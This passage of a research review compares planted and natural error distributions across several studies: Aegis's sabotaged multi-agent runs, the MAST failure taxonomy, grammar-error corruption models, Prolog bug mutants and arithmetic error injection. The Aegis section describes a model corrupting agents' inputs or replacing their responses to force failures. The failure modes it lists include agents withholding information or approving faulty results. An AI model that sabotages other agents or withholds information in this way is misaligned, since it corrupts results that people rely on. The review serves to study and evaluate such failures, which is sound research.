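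2. They chose which agents to sabotage and with which modes. Another model then altered the input an agent received or replaced the agent's response with a faulty one.
3. They kept the run only if the system now failed, and used the list of injected errors as its label.

This produced 9,533 failed runs, or trajectories, with 24,843 injected errors, about 2.6 per run. The runs cover six systems and six collections of tasks, from school mathematics to general research questions.

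The last step can change the type distribution. Injections caused a failure 76.5% of the time in a system where agents debate their answers, but 34.1% of the time in DyLAN, which changes the connections between agents as they work. If systems recover from some modes more easily than others, those modes will make up a smaller share of the resulting failures. Kong and colleagues do not report how often injections of each mode caused a failure.

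Natural errors often do no visible harm either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three newer models and found incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result, in 14%, 43% and 50% of their successful runs. Aegis would have discarded all of these successful runs that contained the error.

To check the labels, three experts who had not seen them named the root-cause error in 100 of the failed runs. Kappa was 0.85 among the experts and averaged 0.81 between the experts and the injected labels. The paper does not explain how it compared one root cause with a label that may list several errors.

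The result suggests that people can recognise the injected modes, but it doesn't show that natural failures look the same. The injection prompts are extreme. Under the step repetition prompt, the agent must get stuck in loops and never finish, whereas an agent that fails naturally might repeat one step twice and then move on.

### The frequencies side by side

The next table compares the shares in the 1,642 natural traces with those calculated from Aegis's counts. All differences and distances are new calculations.

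| Mode | Natural, MAST (%) | Injected, Aegis (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8 | 9.3 | −2.5 |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5 | 7.3 | +5.8 |
| Repeats steps | 15.7 | 6.5 | −9.2 |
| Loses conversation history | 2.8 | 6.7 | +3.9 |
| Does not know when to stop | 12.4 | 8.8 | −3.6 |
| **All system design issues** | **44.2** | **38.6** | **−5.6** |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2 | 7.5 | +5.3 |
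| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |
| Drifts from the task | 7.4 | 7.3 | −0.1 |
| Withholds information | 0.85 | 6.9 | +6.0 |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 | 6.7 | +4.8 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2 | 6.1 | −7.1 |
| **All misalignment between agents** | **32.3** | **41.6** | **+9.3** |
| Stops too early | 6.2 | 6.6 | +0.4 |
| Skips or cuts short verification | 8.2 | 6.5 | −1.7 |
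| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1 | 6.6 | −2.5 |
| **All verification failures** | **23.5** | **19.8** | **−3.7** |

The total variation distance is 0.27 across the 14 modes and 0.09 across the three broad groups. Sampling noise explains little of the 0.27, because noise alone would produce a distance of about 0.03 even if each natural trace supplied only one independent error.

A set with all 14 modes equally common would be 0.28 from the natural shares, so Aegis is hardly closer than a set made without knowledge of natural frequencies. This is largely by design, since Kong and colleagues consider an even spread an advantage that keeps models from favoring one type of error.

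Withheld information is about eight times as common in Aegis as in the natural traces. Labelling may explain part of this gap, since annotators probably miss some natural cases, as with other omissions.

The natural shares are also less fixed than the table suggests. Cemri and colleagues also report shares from an older collection, and those shares are about 0.24 from Aegis. *Maat* (2026), which proposes safeguards against several of these modes, omits their frequencies because MAST's latest revision changed them. *Think Locally* reports shares for its own agents, but they are nearly identical to MAST's, so they cannot serve as an independent natural set.

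### The same numbers with different definitions

Aegis keeps MAST's numbering but renames several modes, and its own definitions don't always match each other. For example, it renames MAST's mode 2.2, a failure to ask for clarification, "Make request ambiguous". The injection prompt makes an agent act on vague information without asking, which is close to MAST's meaning, but the prompt for models that search for errors defines the mode as giving unclear instructions to other agents. For the mode in which an agent does not know when to stop, the latter prompt's example is a recursive function without a base case, which is a bug in the code rather than in the agent's behaviour.

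The table relies on the injection prompts, which mostly follow MAST, so no formal mapping is needed.

Some natural failures also have no clear place among the 14 modes. One example is format errors, in which the model's output lacks the structure that the next step requires. In *MASLab* (2025), the collection of multi-agent systems on which Aegis is mainly built, they account for 22% to 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the task. Aegis includes AgentVerse, but MAST has no separate mode for format errors. The nearest is disobeying the task specification.

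Conversely, some of MAST's 14 modes may not occur in other kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps its own private context. Its categories match MAST's only approximately, and several can correspond to one MAST mode. Step repetition, lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart because they require a shared process. Those three modes make up 20.7% of Aegis's errors, so the distance between Aegis's errors and the natural errors of such teams would be at least 0.21.

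### What the embedding check can detect

Kong and colleagues tested realism with text embeddings rather than by comparing frequencies. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar content have similar lists. They removed superficial clues such as timestamps and file paths, then embedded runs from Aegis and from two natural benchmarks, MAST's collection of traces and Who&When. For Who&When, which comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts worked towards a consensus on the agent and step mainly responsible for each failure.

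Kong and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each set and measured the distances between the averages. Aegis was 0.521 from one natural benchmark and 0.398 from the other, while the two natural benchmarks were 0.490 apart. The planted and natural runs scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 that they are cleanly separated. Kong and colleagues conclude that their data capture the character of authentic failures.

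The check shows that Aegis's runs are not obvious outliers in topic and wording. But an embedding of a whole run probably depends much more on the task than on the error. A conversation about a geometry problem is still mostly about geometry if one agent skips the final check. The embedding model also uses only the first 256 tokens by default, roughly 200 words, and the paper does not mention splitting longer runs into parts. An error near the end of a long run might therefore not have affected the embedding.

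If Aegis had injected only premature stopping into the same tasks, the average embedding might barely have moved, but the total variation distance from MAST's shares would have been 0.94. A simple control would be to embed the original successful runs too. If those runs were as close to the natural failures as the sabotaged runs are, the measure would reflect the tasks and systems rather than the failures.

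### A natural gap as the standard

The check does use a sensible baseline, the distance between two natural sets, much as the Sydney students' errors provided one for GPT-4's planted bugs. MAST's data provide a similar baseline for failure modes. Cemri and colleagues give failure counts for two software-writing systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, running on the same models. By those counts, the two systems' distributions are about 0.58 apart when both use a Qwen model and about 0.19 apart when both use CodeLlama. Aegis's 0.27 lies between these two natural distances.

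This is only mildly reassuring, because a baseline is easier to meet when the natural sets differ more from each other. MAST and Who&When differ in their tasks, systems and collection methods, so a planted set could be quite unrealistic and still stay within the distance between them. Small samples also inflate the baseline, and the counts for ChatDev and MetaGPT cover far fewer runs than the main comparison.

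A stricter baseline would use natural runs from the same systems and tasks as the planted set, with similar sample sizes and the same annotators. It should also report the range of each mode's frequency across natural systems. If withheld information stayed at or below 2% in every natural system, Aegis's 6.9% would be unrealistic even if its total distance from the natural data were smaller than the distance between any two natural systems.

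### Root causes and visible symptoms

In agent systems, an early fault often causes later ones, so the type distribution depends on whether annotators count only root causes or every visible error. Suppose a team fails on 100 tasks. In 50 runs, one agent disobeys the specification, and in the other 50, one agent withholds information. In all 100, a checker then approves the faulty result. Counting only root causes gives 50% for each of the first two modes. Counting every visible error gives 25% for each of those modes and 50% for incorrect verification. The total variation distance between these two distributions for the same runs is 0.50.

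Aegis labels only the errors it injected, not the mistakes they cause. MAST's annotators record the modes they find in a trace, which may include mistakes caused by earlier ones. Some of the 0.27 could come from this difference in counting. For instance, repeated steps may often result from another fault, such as a lost instruction, which might help explain why they are more than twice as common in MAST. The published shares are not enough to determine how large this effect is.

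In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces of agents searching the web or fixing software, an average of 5.68 per trace. In one example, a coding agent received a repository's directory listing as a block of text but treated it as a list of file names, so its code went through the text one character at a time and printed "Directory structure" as a column of letters. The agent then remarked that the variable did not seem to contain file paths, but did not investigate.

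The annotators labelled the code as resource abuse, the printed letters as a formatting error and the remark as a hallucination. All three seem to follow from one misunderstanding, so an annotator looking for root causes would probably have recorded only one error, perhaps under a fourth category, misinterpretation of a tool's output.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, and annotators rated about 44% of these as low impact. A collection restricted to errors that cause failure, like Aegis, would probably contain fewer of them. TRAIL's distribution is also not entirely natural, because the team gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

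Deciding where a chain of errors begins takes judgment. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts assessed agents that had to combine information to solve puzzles. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.398 for the experts' judgments of whether the agents had properly established the facts they shared, the first of four stages at which collaboration can break down.

Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from a review of 63 traces, in which reviewers changed about 5% of the steps. But only 29% of steps in TRAIL contain an error. If the reviewed traces were typical and every change concerned a faulty step, reviewers would have revised about 17% of the faulty steps. The reviewers also checked existing labels rather than finding errors independently.

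### From injected failures to real ones

Who&When would be a better natural counterpart for Aegis than MAST in one respect, because it records one decisive error per failure. But it has only 184 annotated errors, so the noise floor for 14 modes would be about 0.10. Its experts described each mistake in their own words, and Kong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each description to the closest of the 14 modes, with no "other" category. They do not publish each mode's share.

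In one case, an agent supplied the wrong ticket prices, and a second agent used them to conclude that an annual pass was too expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a later checking agent as the source of the error. A model trained on Aegis identified the right agent, but it attributed the error to the agent stopping too early and classified it as missing verification. Kong and colleagues count this as a correct diagnosis, although a wrong price does not clearly belong to any of the 14 modes.

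Training on injected failures helped much more on other injected failures than on natural ones. The next table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before and after training.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent, injected failures | 35.8 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| Faulty agent, natural failures | 49.9 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| Error mode, injected failures | 20.2 | 27.5 | 11.2 |
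| Error mode, natural failures | 1.6 | 9.9 | 8.7 |

Training improved identification of the faulty agent by about 41 points on injected failures and one point on natural ones. For identifying the error mode, training brought a larger gain on natural failures, but the final score was barely above random guessing. OpenAI's o3, without this training, reached 14.9%.

After the second pass through the data, further training kept improving results on injected failures but worsened them on natural ones. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the model learning stylistic patterns of the synthetic data. If so, those patterns must have been present even in runs that the embedding check had placed close to real ones. The uneven gains may also reflect differences in error types, counting rules or the forced assignment of labels on Who&When, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

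## Language learners and Prolog students: generators given the target frequencies

Aegis spreads its planted errors evenly over 14 failure modes. A generator can instead aim for the frequencies of natural errors, as GPT-4 did with student bugs when its prompt listed those frequencies. Other teams have a program, rather than the model, decide how many errors of each type to plant. The natural errors in this section come from people writing English or learning the programming language Prolog.

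A generator that isn't given target frequencies produces its own mix of error types. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), a language model added grammatical errors to short messages, and 52% of those errors concerned verbs. In three collections of learner English, errors of verb tense, form and agreement make up 11% to 14% of all errors, though the two sets of categories don't correspond exactly.

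### One tag for each sentence

Models that correct grammar need many pairs of faulty and correct sentences for training. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2021) trained another model to make such pairs. It takes a clean sentence and a tag for a type of error, and writes a faulty version. Given "There were a lot of sheep" and the tag for noun inflection, it writes "There were a lot of sheeps".

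The 25 tags come from ERRANT, a program described in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017). ERRANT compares a faulty sentence with its correction, picks out each edit and assigns it a type using rules about spelling and parts of speech. It can label any corrected text, so collections with different annotation schemes can share a taxonomy.

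Stahlberg and Kumar use an example of four clean sentences to illustrate how to reach a target. The target is 25% agreement errors, such as a singular verb with a plural subject, and 75% word-order errors. Each sentence gets one tag, so one must get the agreement tag and three the word-order tag. The corruption model generates a faulty version of each sentence under each tag and scores it. The method then picks the assignment of tags that meets the target with the highest total score.

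The next table uses published scores for the sheep sentence and invented scores for the others. The scores are log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Sentence | Agreement error | Word-order error | Tag received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.50 | Word order |
| 2 ("There were a lot of sheep") | −0.44 | −1.87 | Agreement |
| 3 | −1.20 | −0.90 | Word order |
| 4 | −2.00 | −0.80 | Word order |

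Sentence 1 has the best score for an agreement error, but sentence 2 gets that tag because it would otherwise need a word-order error, and "There were a lot sheep of" is an improbable mistake. The total score would then fall from −2.64 to −3.87.

This method meets the target exactly, but the model has to try every tag on every sentence. A faster method draws a tag at random for each sentence, using the target shares as probabilities. With four sentences, it gives exactly one agreement error only 42% of the time. Over the 200 million sentences that Stahlberg and Kumar eventually corrupted, such deviations from the target are negligible.

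Exact allotment also tended to produce worse training data. In the best set-up, the resulting correction model scored 42.7 with exact allotment and 48.0 with random tags. Stahlberg and Kumar suspect that giving each tag to the sentences it suits best makes the errors duller and more systematic.

### The requested error and the actual one

Both methods control which tags the model receives, but the errors it writes may not match those tags. In the published examples, the tags for spelling, word formation, noun inflection and verb inflection all produce "There were a lot of sheeps". The tag for "other" produces "There were many sheep", which contains no error.

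The model can also add errors that nobody requested. *Evaluation of large-scale synthetic data for Grammar Error Correction* (Bannihatti Kumar, 2022) shows a sentence about planning a calendar of events in which the model misspelled "locale", changed "related" to "relating" and inserted "(Environment + Agriculture)". Each sentence has one tag but many contain several errors, so the error-type frequencies can miss the target even when the tag frequencies match it.

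Bannihatti Kumar's ERRANT counts suggest that this happened. Spelling makes up 7.7% of the errors in the tagged data, compared with 3.7% in W&I+LOCNESS, the collection of essays whose development set supplied the main target. Errors of verb tense, form and agreement make up 7.3% of the errors in the tagged data and 11.9% in W&I+LOCNESS. The total variation distance between the two is already 0.08 with only five categories: determiners, prepositions, these verb errors, spelling and everything else.

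A generator could match the frequencies of all 25 tags and still produce the wrong mix of errors within a tag. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer breakdown of W&I+LOCNESS, in which 43% of determiner errors are missing words such as "the", 37% are unnecessary words and 20% are wrong choices. A generator that only deleted determiners could still meet its target for determiner errors. ERRANT's finer level, with about 55 labels, would show the difference.

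### Did matching improve correction?

Stahlberg and Kumar trained correction models on the same correct sentences, paired with different faulty versions. They measured F0.5, which combines the share of a model's corrections that are right with the share of errors it corrects, and gives more weight to the first. Training on people's own errors gave a score of 50.4. Training on errors from a corruption model without tags gave at most 42.4, and training on tagged errors that matched the test set's error-type frequencies gave up to 48.0.

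The tags set the error frequencies, but they also make the model write types of error that it would otherwise avoid, so this result may be weaker support for matching than it looks. The tags helped only one of the two model designs. With the other, the score was 42.4 without tags and at most 39.4 with them, although the target was the same.

In a further experiment, Stahlberg and Kumar varied the target frequencies. They divided the development set by the writers' proficiency level, measured each group's error frequencies on half of its sentences, and tested the correction models on the other half.

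| Writers in the test set | F0.5, planted with the group's own frequencies | F0.5, planted with native frequencies | F0.5, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| Intermediate learners | 46.0 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Advanced learners | 37.1 | 42.8 | 44.1 |
| Native speakers | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Stahlberg and Kumar emphasize the last row, where planted errors with native frequencies did slightly better than real errors by writers of mixed levels. They conclude that the right distribution is crucial for native English. But native frequencies also beat the learners' own frequencies at every level, by 5.7 points for advanced learners. If matching were the main reason for the gains, each group's own frequencies should have worked best. Native speakers make relatively more punctuation and spelling errors, and training on these may help with all kinds of writing. Each test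 set has only about 500 sentences, so the smaller differences could be noise.

One version of the 200 million sentences used all 25 tags equally often, which allowed a more direct test. After pre-training on these sentences and further training on real errors, the best models scored 54.5 with equal frequencies, 54.7 with matched frequencies and 51.9 without tags. At this stage, nearly all of the benefit of tags came from covering many error types rather than from matching their frequencies. The models may have learned the natural frequencies from the later training on real errors.

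### Prolog bugs and the missing cuts

LogMorph is a more recent generator that is given target frequencies for bugs in student programs. For *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?*, Brancas, Carreira and colleagues (2026) collected 7,201 submissions from 265 undergraduates and classified the bugs in 200 of the submissions by hand. They left out the most common finding, a missing part of the program, because it usually meant a student was testing unfinished work.

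LogMorph starts from a correct program and works in four steps:

1. It lists every place where each kind of bug could go.
2. It picks one at random, with weights based on the students' frequencies.
3. It changes the code at that place.
4. It runs the tests, and starts again from step 2 if the program still passes them all or fails to load.

Brancas and colleagues compared 16,000 of the resulting programs, called mutants, with the students' bugs. Most categories differed in frequency by no more than two percentage points, but some of the published examples differed by more.

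| Category | Students (%) | LogMorph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 20.79 | 21.42 |
| Wrong argument | 15.35 | 14.43 |
| Wrong predicate name (similar to calling the wrong function) | 9.41 | 12.68 |
| Unneeded condition in a rule | 4.95 | 7.49 |
| Missing cut | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| Extra cut | 1.98 | 0.35 |

The cut, written as an exclamation mark, stops Prolog from looking for alternative answers. For example, a program can find the larger of two numbers with two rules. The first rule returns the first number if it is at least as large as the second, with a cut after the comparison. The second rule returns the second number. Without the cut, Prolog's first answer for 3 and 2 is still 3, but it will return 2 if the user asks for another.

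Cut bugs fell from 6.93% of the total to 1.30% for two reasons. A cut can be removed only from a program that has one. The removal must also make a test fail, and a test that checks only Prolog's first answer would not detect the missing cut in this example. Brancas and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the tests.

The weights support both explanations, that some programs had no place for a given change and that some mutants passed every test. If every kind of change were possible in every program and every mutant failed a test, the weights would give about 8.3% missing cuts and 1.4% extra cuts. Extra cuts reached only a quarter of their expected share, and a shortage of places can hardly explain this because an extra cut can go into almost any rule. Missing cuts fell to about a ninth of their expected share, which fits a combination of both causes.

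Raising the weights could restore the missing cut bugs, but their odds of selection would have to be about 5.7 times as high. Brancas and colleagues lowered the weights for wrong variables and wrong arguments, which nearly always fail a test and would otherwise have been too common. The additional cut bugs would all come from the few programs where a cut affects the test results, so the set would match the target better but contain many near-duplicates.

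Some target frequencies cannot be reached at any weight. Marcuzzi and colleagues planted learner errors in instructions for language models and could not raise the rate of determiner errors above about 28% of words, even by using every suitable place. One alternative is to choose error types that suit each sentence. In *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025), one model predicts which errors an Arabic sentence could contain, and a second model plants them. This should avoid impossible targets, but the type distribution then depends partly on which sentences are used.

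LogMorph's close match in the other categories is also less informative than it seems, because the same 200 submissions were used to set its weights and to judge its output. The students' percentages are consistent with a total of 202 bugs, so the 15.35% for wrong arguments has a standard error of 2.5 points. A different 200 submissions could easily have shifted that percentage by more than the two points that separate LogMorph from the students in most categories. Matching a category's frequency also doesn't guarantee that the bugs in it are realistic. For example, one of LogMorph's unneeded conditions checks whether an empty list is smaller than an unused variable, which Brancas and colleagues say no student would write.

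### Matching within each level

Beginners and advanced learners make different errors, so a generator can match learners as a whole without matching either group. Suppose that 70% of beginners' errors are spelling errors and 30% are punctuation errors, that advanced learners have the opposite shares, and that both groups make equally many errors. A generator that swapped the two groups' shares would still produce 50% of each type overall, so the pooled gap would be zero. Within each group, however, the total variation distance would be 0.40 and the JSD 0.12 bits.

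The target that Stahlberg and Kumar used most is pooled in this way. The organizers of the competition that introduced W&I+LOCNESS balanced the data across levels, according to the University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* page. The combined frequencies therefore describe a mixture of beginner, intermediate and advanced learners and native speakers that may not resemble any real group of users.

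Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, compared synthetic and natural error-type frequencies separately for each level. Nguyen trained a language model on learner essays with marked errors to write new essays, with errors, for a given level or score. The model received no list of frequencies and had to learn them from the examples.

Nguyen calculated the JSD between real and synthetic errors at every level in three collections. Most values were below 0.25, and most of those for FCE, a collection of exam essays, were below 0.10. The largest values were mainly at the lowest and highest levels, which have the fewest essays. The exact values appear only in a chart, and Nguyen does not give the base of the logarithm.

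Sampling noise could explain part of that pattern. For two samples of equal size, the noise floor of the JSD in natural logarithms is roughly (K − 1)/(4n), where K is the number of error types and n is the number of errors in each sample. FCE has 77 error types, so 200 errors per sample would give a floor of about 0.095, or somewhat less if many types are rare. A fixed threshold such as 0.10 is therefore much stricter for a level with few essays.

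Even if the shares of each error type matched perfectly at every level, the pooled shares might not. Nguyen's synthetic essays generally contain fewer errors per 100 words than real ones, and the gap tends to be larger at lower levels. In the spelling example, suppose that real beginners make twice as many errors as real advanced learners, but synthetic beginners make only as many as synthetic advanced learners. Spelling would then account for 57% of all real errors but 50% of synthetic ones, even though its share within each group is correct. Too few errors at low levels may be a common problem, since Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, also found weak writing hard to imitate.

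Scoring models trained on Nguyen's essays usually did better than those trained on essays from a generator that had not seen marked errors. On one collection, they assigned the right level to 69.8% of real essays, compared with 58.8% for the other models. But Nguyen gives no JSD for the other generator's essays, so it is unclear whether a closer match in error types caused the improvement.

### When the same labeller builds and checks the data

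The largest mismatch occurred in ELLIPSE, the only one of Nguyen's collections without human corrections. A program called GECToR corrected the essays, and ERRANT labelled the differences. Missing punctuation made up 14.2% of the errors in the real essays and 31.1% in the synthetic ones. Nguyen suspects that the automatic labels caused the mismatch but cannot separate their effect from the effects of the essays and the generator.

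An automatic labeller can also hide a mismatch. Suppose that 20% of natural errors are type A and 10% are type B, but the labeller marks both as A. A generator trained on these labels might learn to make 30% of its errors type A and none type B. The same labeller would then mark 30% of the errors in each set as type A, and the frequencies would appear to match perfectly.

ERRANT's "other" category carries this risk. It holds 23% of the errors in Bannihatti Kumar's sample of the tagged data. In *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020), a second program assigned a more specific grammatical type to about 60% of the learner errors that ERRANT had called "other". These errors were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about 80 types. As with the chatbot errors, equal shares of "other" in the synthetic and natural data would therefore be weak evidence that the errors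 match.

Human raters mostly accept ERRANT's labels. In the study by Bryant and colleagues, experts rated at least 95% of them good or acceptable. In a newer test in *METC* (Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk, 2026), annotators who did not know which system had produced a label rated 71.1% of ERRANT's English labels good, 21.4% acceptable and 7.5% bad. Two annotators agreed on a label's rating only 65.1% of the time. Both studies used errors made by people, and ERRANT may do worse on planted errors that no person would make.

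### Matching or balancing

Some designers don't want natural frequencies. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) made 20,000 training examples for models that check an argument step by step. They started from correct chains of logical deductions, planted an error in one step and recalculated the steps after it. They then reduced the most frequent of their 11 error types to make the set more balanced.

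The templates for the deductions made those types frequent, and nobody had measured how often models make such errors naturally. As with LogMorph, the material limited which errors were possible. For example, confusing "exactly one of these is true" with "at least one is true" requires a step that uses an "exactly one" rule.

The final set is still far from even. The three largest types, with 3,610, 3,609 and 3,598 examples, make up 54% of it, and the smallest makes up 2.9%. The similar counts for the largest three suggest a cap of about 3,600 per type. Training on the set raised the average F1 score for checking mathematical solutions from 4.1 to 19.2. But Chi and Wang did not train a model on an unbalanced version, so we can't tell whether balancing contributed to the gain.

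Balancing the error types gives a model more examples of the rare ones. If a type makes up 0.5% of natural errors, a matched training set of 2,000 errors contains only about ten examples of it, probably too few to learn from. But a model trained on balanced errors may predict rare errors too often, much as hallucination detectors trained on PsiloQA flagged too many words. Training on varied planted errors first and real errors afterwards, as Stahlberg and Kumar did, may reduce that risk.

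Matching makes more sense when the aim is to predict effects in real use. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested whether grammatical errors in prompts make language models more biased. With errors in about 30% of the words, preposition errors raised the bias score on a test of occupational gender stereotypes by 8.2 points, and determiner errors raised it by 1.9. The expected effect on real users therefore depends on which errors they make.

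The increase in bias also depends on which learners' errors set the target frequencies. Marcuzzi and colleagues combined four types of error in the proportions found in FCE, where spelling makes up 22% of errors of those types. In NUCLE, another learner collection, it makes up less than 1%. When the separate effects of the four types are weighted by their shares, bias increases by an average of 4.7 points with FCE's proportions and 4.1 with NUCLE's.

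A test set can combine balancing and matching. Suppose a common type makes up 90% of natural errors and a rare type 10%, and a checker catches 90% of the common type and 30% of the rare one. Its true catch rate is 84%, but a balanced test would give 60%. Weighting the two catch rates by their natural shares corrects the estimate to 84%.

With 200 errors in total, the balanced test cuts the standard error for the rare type from 10.2 points to 4.6, but slightly raises the standard error of the overall estimate, from 2.3 points to 2.7. The weighting works only if the natural shares are known and the planted errors of each type are about as hard to catch as natural ones.

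## Arithmetic slips: close coverage of natural errors without the expected benefit

A planted error can match a natural one digit for digit and still be easier to catch. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in small language models trained to correct their own mistakes. The natural errors in the study come from models.

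Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, often produces models that correct their own mistakes, but it is expensive. Wu and colleagues tried a cheaper method from self-driving cars. A program trained only on good driving drifted to the edge of its lane because it had no examples of how to recover. Its developers fixed this by artificially shifting the camera during training and teaching the program to steer back.

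### Planting wrong digits

Wu and colleagues used three open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The two tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles by always filling a cell that has only one possible number. The researchers trained one copy of each model on correct solutions only, and a second copy on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

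In one example, the model has to add 9,872 and 86,380 as part of a longer multiplication. The injector replaces the correct step with three others:

1. The wrong sum, 106,252.
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The correct sum, 96,252.

The team masked the wrong sum during training, so the model did not learn to write it. The model could still read the sum, and it learned to write the two steps that follow.

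The wrong sum in this example is a carry error. The injector picks a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry, and treats the 9 as a 10 or the 10 as a 9. Half of the errors planted in additions are carry errors. The rest change one digit, change two neighbouring digits or add a small random number. Errors planted in multiplication steps are always one of these last three kinds.

Wu and colleagues chose the error types after inspecting mistakes by Qwen and an older Gemma model. But they tuned the frequencies to give the Gemma model the highest accuracy after training, not to match how often each type occurs naturally. In Sudoku, half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

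### Matching exact errors instead of types

To check how realistic the multiplication errors were, the team compared exact errors. They took 100 solutions in which a model trained on correct solutions had made a calculation error, cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and drew 10,000 planted errors for that step. The model's own error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. (Qwen's sample was probably not exactly 100, since 95.3% of 100 is not a whole number.)

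This test is easier to pass than it sounds. The injector makes any particular change to two neighbouring digits of a six-digit sum with a probability of about 0.04%, or about four times in 10,000 draws. High coverage therefore mainly shows that the models' mistakes rarely affected more than two neighbouring digits.

The injector gave the model's exact wrong answer a probability above 15% for about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's. The carry rule is practically the only one that can give a single wrong answer that much probability, so at least that share of each model's errors must have been carry errors.

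This makes it possible to compare type frequencies, which the paper does not do. A typical solution has four multiplication steps and three additions, and the injector picks steps at random. Carry errors therefore make up only about 21% of the planted errors, and the total variation distance from Qwen's natural errors is at least 0.49. The exact-error check does not detect this difference in frequencies because it starts from the steps where the model went wrong. It tests which wrong answer the injector would produce there, but not how often the injector plants errors at similar steps.

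### High scores on planted errors only

Wu and colleagues tested correction by giving the models trained on planted errors a solution that ended with an error and letting them continue. The natural errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions, so they are on-policy for a closely related model, not the one being tested.

| Model and task | Response | Planted errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
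|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Flags the error | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrects it | 99 | 40 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Flags the error | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Flags the error | 94 | 8 |

Models often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again, but it is unclear how often because the paper's two accounts conflict. It reports that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct, or about 15% of all cases. Elsewhere, it says models almost always repeat an error that they flag but don't correct. Qwen flagged the error without correcting it in 38% of all cases, so the first figure implies that it repeated the error in only about two-fifths of those.

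Final answers improved little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. Qwen's gain in multiplication was small partly because the copy trained on correct solutions already scored 92%. If each wrong answer contained one error, correcting 40% of those errors would add only about three points.

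The mismatch in type frequencies cannot explain Qwen's drop from 99% to 40%. The test used the first planted error in each solution, and because the multiplication steps come first, only about 7.5% of these were carry errors. Even if all of Qwen's failures on planted errors were carry errors, it still corrected about 87% of the planted carry errors. At that rate, it would have corrected at least 61% of the natural errors. Qwen's natural carry errors must therefore have been harder to correct than the planted ones.

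### Why the same error might be harder to correct

One possible reason is that the injector puts errors at random steps, while a model makes them at steps that are difficult for it, so the context around the errors differs. Differences in style are an unlikely cause in multiplication, because all the solutions follow the same format and everything before the first error is correct. But the numbers may differ, for example if Qwen's errors cluster in additions with several carries.

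Another possibility is that the model makes the same error when it checks the sum. If it gets 106,252 when it first adds the two numbers, it may well get 106,252 again, which would explain the repeated mistakes. The tested model only read the error and did not make it, so no internal state can have carried over from the original calculation. Both copies would have to tend to miscalculate the same sums, which is plausible because they started from the same model.

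Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar weakness in models trained on artificial word problems. They could predict from a model's internal activity, with 99% accuracy, whether it had enough information to calculate a given quantity. But when the model had just started on a quantity it could not yet calculate, they could detect the mistake this way only about 60% of the time.

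Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn one circuit for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the result of the check. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that calculating and checking were separate in four small models. The models checked simple additions largely by comparing digits in the text, before their later layers had worked out the sum. When a solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then gave 16 as the final answer, the digits matched, and one Qwen model handled only about 12% of such cases correctly, although it could always calculate the right sum. Feeding activity from a later layer back into an early one raised its accuracy by about 81 percentage points. But these errors were planted, so the separation does not by itself explain why natural errors are harder.

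The experiments by Wu and colleagues do not separate the effect of difficult surroundings from the effect of errors that look right. One test would be to plant a different wrong answer at the exact steps where Qwen fails. If Qwen corrected those errors, the surroundings could not be the main problem. Another test would be to give Qwen errors that Gemma made at steps Qwen gets right.

The multiplication experiments rule out some simpler explanations for the missing benefit. The injector could produce nearly all of the natural errors. More random sampling of the output made little difference, and neither did extra weight on the correction steps for Qwen. Sudoku was meant to test whether the models failed because checking a sum is as hard as calculating it. Checking a Sudoku move is easy, yet Qwen still flagged only 8% of the natural errors. But the check that the injector could produce the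 natural errors covered only multiplication, so the planted Sudoku errors may not have matched the natural ones.

### Is the training method at fault?

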